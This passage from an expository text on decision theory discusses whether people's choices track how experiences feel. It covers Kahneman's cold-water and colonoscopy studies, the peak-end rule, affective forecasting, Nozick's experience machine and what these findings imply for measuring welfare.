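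The weighted sum can also favour changes she has good reason to resist. If joining a cult would make her adore a life she now thinks worthless, strong enough devotion later would outweigh her present objections. To avoid this, she could give some later selves little or no weight because their values are bad or because someone manipulated them. But then she needs a view about which values are worth having, and she can't derive one from her utilities at different times.

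According to Randell, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks no such compromise is necessary, because a person's present utilities can already take her later ones into account. If the woman now wants a life she will later be glad of, she can give adoption a higher utility today without weighing one self against another. This fits the theorem well, since an outcome can include what she will later want and whether she gets it. But it depends entirely on her present preferences, so if she doesn't care how her later self will feel, the theorem gives her no reason to start caring.

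## Whether people's choices track how experiences feel

The woman deciding whether to adopt hasn't tried one of the ways of life she is choosing between. Choosing between two experiences seems easier for someone who has already had both, but people don't always repeat the one that felt better. In some psychology experiments, most people chose to repeat the one that had hurt more.

### Two toasters

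*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An economist who knew only his choices would conclude that the shocks don't matter to him.

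Economists have traditionally ignored experienced utility for two reasons. They thought nobody could measure feelings, and that measuring them was unnecessary because a rational person who wants to feel good will choose whatever feels best. The amnesic is a counterexample to the second claim. Kahneman and colleagues dispute the first by pointing out that people can rate pain while they feel it, and that different people's ratings rise similarly with the strength of an electric shock.

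Unlike vNM utilities, feelings also have a natural zero, at which a person feels neither good nor bad. This shared zero helps us compare different people's feelings, but it doesn't establish that two patients who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 hurt equally.

### Adding up moments

A holiday or an operation consists of many moments, so we need a rule for combining them into a total. Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions.

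1. Adding a period in which the person feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

If we also assume that tiny changes in feeling never reverse a clear ranking, these conditions hold if and only if we can rank experiences by

∫ v(f(t)) dt,

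where f(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and is zero for a neutral moment. In other words, we convert each moment's rating into a value and add up the values over time.

We need v because a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. Suppose we judge that one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4. Then v must make 8 three times as bad as 4. Here we use duration to measure how much worse one level is than another, as we used probability in the standard gamble. So even with a perfect record of someone's feelings, we can't calculate a total until somebody judges how much a longer pain matters compared with a stronger one. We can add up the ratings themselves only under the further condition that raising the ratings of two experiences by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which has the higher total.

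The formula implies that the order of the moments doesn't matter, except where it changes how they feel. A long walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis, but the walker's ratings already reflect her tiredness. The formula can't take account of a preference for a life that gets better over one that gets worse, if both contain the same feelings in a different order. The third condition excludes such a preference, much as the condition for Markov rewards excludes keeping a promise for its own sake. Kahneman and colleagues intend their theory only for cases where we have already decided that feelings are what matters.

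### Ninety seconds in cold water

Pain should be a suitable test of whether choices track how experiences feel. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. For most students, the last 30 seconds still hurt, but less. Half of the students did the short trial first. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

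The experimenter then told each student he would have to repeat one of the trials, and let him choose which. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

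Most students also said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Six thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference in length. But their beliefs about length had little to do with their choices. People who compare written descriptions of two such trials almost always pick the short one. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the memory they disliked less.

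The students' choice seems to be a mistake by their own standards. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept his hand in the warming water if someone had offered him a towel after 60 seconds. Accepting some extra pain for a better memory could be reasonable, since memories can affect how someone feels later. The total utility of a safari, for example, includes the pleasure of telling friends about it. But nothing the students said suggested that they were making this trade.

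### The peak-end rule

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience by the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one study, participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill.

| Ratings | Sum | Average of peak and end |
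|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 |

The second experience contains five more minutes of discomfort, but participants judged it much less unpleasant, as the rule predicts.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final pain ratings, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

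*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested whether a milder ending would change what patients remembered. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients didn't know which one they were having.

| | Normal | Extended |
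|---|---|---|
| Average pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The trial provides good evidence that a milder ending leads patients to remember less discomfort, since the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that it changes what patients later do is weak. When the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41 percent higher in the extended group, but the 95 percent interval ran from 2 to 96 percent, so this difference could be due to chance.

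The trial also suggests that the peak and the end are not especially important. Patients' remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their pain at the worst moment (0.44) or over the last three minutes (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later evaluations, about as strong as the correlation for the average of the whole experience. Duration had almost no effect.

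These explanations are hard to separate, because an experience with a terrible peak usually has a bad average too. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in everyday life. In 131,575 reports, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland rated their happiness several times a day for four weeks, and afterwards they said how happy they were in general. A person's average rating explained 46 percent of the variation in these final answers, and adding the happiest and last ratings raised this only to 48 percent. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their own average rating, the happiest and last ratings made no detectable difference.

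The effect may also fade. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier research in which peaks and endings predicted people's evaluations for the first few weeks, but less well after that, when people relied more on their general knowledge of such events.

Memory therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to how an experience felt on average but a poor guide to how long it lasted. Someone choosing between two restaurants she knows will probably pick the one she enjoyed more. People are more likely to choose the worse experience when the options differ mainly in length, as when a patient chooses between a short, painful treatment and a long, moderately painful one. The time trade-off may avoid some of these mistakes because the interviewer states the number of years, and people do take duration into account when they attend to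 it.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People have to predict how a new experience will feel. In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being given or refused a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years. But people who had been through the decision reported similar happiness whether or not they had got the post. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people underestimate how readily they will come to terms with a disappointment, for example by deciding that the post wasn't right for them.

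The comparison was between different people, so it couldn't show how wrong any one professor was. Other studies followed the same people over time. In 2000, Wilson and colleagues found that American college football fans overestimated how long a win or a loss would affect their happiness. Fans made more moderate predictions if they first described what else they would do in the days after the game, apparently because they otherwise thought about the game and forgot about their classes, meals and friends.

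Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, call this kind of exaggeration a *focusing illusion*. They think people also underestimate how far they will get used to a change. Someone imagining life as a paraplegic may picture the day of the accident instead of an ordinary day ten years later. Similarly, a healthy person may think only of the shock of losing a kidney.

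Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks a fan how happy she will be a week after her team loses. She imagines thinking about the loss and answers 3 out of 10. A week after the loss, the researcher asks how happy she is, without mentioning the game. She is enjoying lunch with a friend and answers 7. The researcher records an error of four points, but the fan may feel just as bad about the game as she predicted.

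Levine and colleagues tested how well people predict their feelings about an election and an exam grade. Participants accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated its effect only when they predicted their feelings in general, and most of them had misread that question as being about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that many studies without this ambiguity had also found overestimation.

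Later research by Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues supports part of each position. In 2019 they reported on 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans reacting to the 2016 presidential election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or what their general mood would be.

The errors about frequency and mood matter most for someone making a decision, because the total utility of a choice depends on how she feels throughout the day. Our nurse might correctly predict that she will be sad whenever she thinks about her father, but she may still overestimate how unhappy she would be abroad if she doesn't consider how often she will think about him.

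### Knowingly choosing less happiness

People also choose options they don't expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked Americans which of two imagined options they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but required unusual hours and allowed only about six.

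The two answers agreed in about 83 percent of cases overall, but the rate varied widely between scenarios. The disagreements were systematic. In the example of the two jobs, more people chose the higher salary than expected it to make them happier. Benjamin and colleagues also asked how each option would affect other parts of life. When people expected two options to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the one that promised a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

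These choices were imaginary, and people who answer both questions in a row may try to make their answers consistent. In a later study, Benjamin and colleagues asked 561 American medical students about a real decision, how they had just ranked hospitals for their further training. The students' rankings implied different trade-offs between a hospital's prestige and its other features, for example, than did their ratings of how happy they expected to be there.

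The 83 percent figure compares choices with predicted happiness, and the predictions may be wrong, so it doesn't show that choices track feelings 83 percent of the time. Someone could choose the better-paid job for her family's sake, expecting to be less happy, and end up happier.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a more extreme choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would connect yourself to it for life. He thought that people would refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it. He thought they also want contact with a reality that nobody has designed for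 them.

If this is correct, people care about more than how their lives feel to them. But someone might refuse to connect to the experience machine for other reasons. In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers reported that 84 percent of the students he asked would not connect, but some gave reasons that Nozick had told readers to set aside, such as that the machine might break down or that they would miss their families.

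Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could stay or return to their real lives. He told some that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, told others that they were rich artists living in Monaco, and told a third group nothing about their real lives. Weijers later asked about a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half in the real world, and now had to choose one for good. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences.

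| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Connect to the machine (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in it, real life is in prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in it, real life is unknown (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Stay in it, real life is in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Machine life for a stranger (Weijers) | 55% |
| Connect to the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Take the pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |

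People are much less willing to enter Nozick's experience machine than to stay in it. If they cared only about contact with reality, they would choose to leave in every version of De Brigard's question. Many people who refuse to enter are therefore probably attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real.

This weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't show that people care only about feelings. Someone may stay in the machine because she loves the people she knows there, even after learning that they are simulations. About half of the students would also leave the machine for a life they knew nothing about, with no promise that it would feel better. The pill differs from the machine because a person who takes it can go on living among real friends. De Brigard's groups were small, so the difference between 46 and 50 percent may be due to chance.

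The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can apply whether or not people's choices track how their experiences feel. For example, a person who cares whether her friends are real can give different utilities to two futures that feel exactly the same, and a record of her feelings would not reveal the difference in utility.

### What follows for welfare

Suppose first that a person's welfare depends only on how her life feels. Her choices are then fallible evidence of her welfare. The long trial was worse for the students who chose it, and a machine that learned from their choices would give them more pain than necessary. Someone who takes the better-paid job and is less happy has made her own life worse, even if her family benefits. This view supports measuring feelings directly. Kahneman and Sugden consider using these measurements to evaluate policies, and discuss a method in which people divide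 the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. Direct measurements would also give a utilitarian a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, as Sen's objection to Harsanyi requires.

If instead a person is better off when she gets what matters most to her, happiness scores leave out part of her welfare, because they reflect her sense of purpose and whether her friends are real only through the effects on her mood. The Global Flourishing Study, whose first results appeared in 2025, separately measured happiness, meaning, relationships, health and other parts of life among more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Several middle-income countries did better on meaning and relationships than some richer countries whose people rated their lives more highly. A ranking by happiness alone would miss such differences. But the study didn't measure how much happiness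 people would give up for more meaning, so it doesn't show how to combine the measures.

Choices are an imperfect measure on this view too. The cold-water students presumably wanted less pain, but they chose the long trial, which involved more. Respecting their priorities would mean telling them that the long trial included everything in the short one, and then letting them choose.

The two views also lead to different advice for a doctor who could extend a colonoscopy to improve the patient's memory of it. If only feelings count, she should extend it whenever the expected benefit of future examinations outweighs the extra discomfort. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) objects that patients would consider adding pain a significant decision, so a doctor who does it without telling them fails to respect their autonomy. Telling them might weaken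 the effect, though nobody has tested this. His argument also depends on the extension making patients more likely to return, a result that appeared in the trial only after statistical adjustment.

The evidence that people make mistakes does not by itself justify overriding their choices. Kahneman and colleagues reject the argument that we should leave people alone because they know what is good for them, but they think there are better arguments for leaving people alone, such as the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power.

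Benjamin and colleagues have tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. In a 2014 study, they asked people to choose between two situations that differed in aspects of well-being, such as their happiness, their health and how well their family was doing. A government could use such choices to decide how much each aspect matters, and surveys to measure how much of it people have. This method gives weight to goals other than happiness, and it doesn't require people to predict how a new job or a child will make them feel. But people still have to compare a little more happiness with a little more freedom or health, and their answers may depend on how the researcher describes the options, as they do for gambles.
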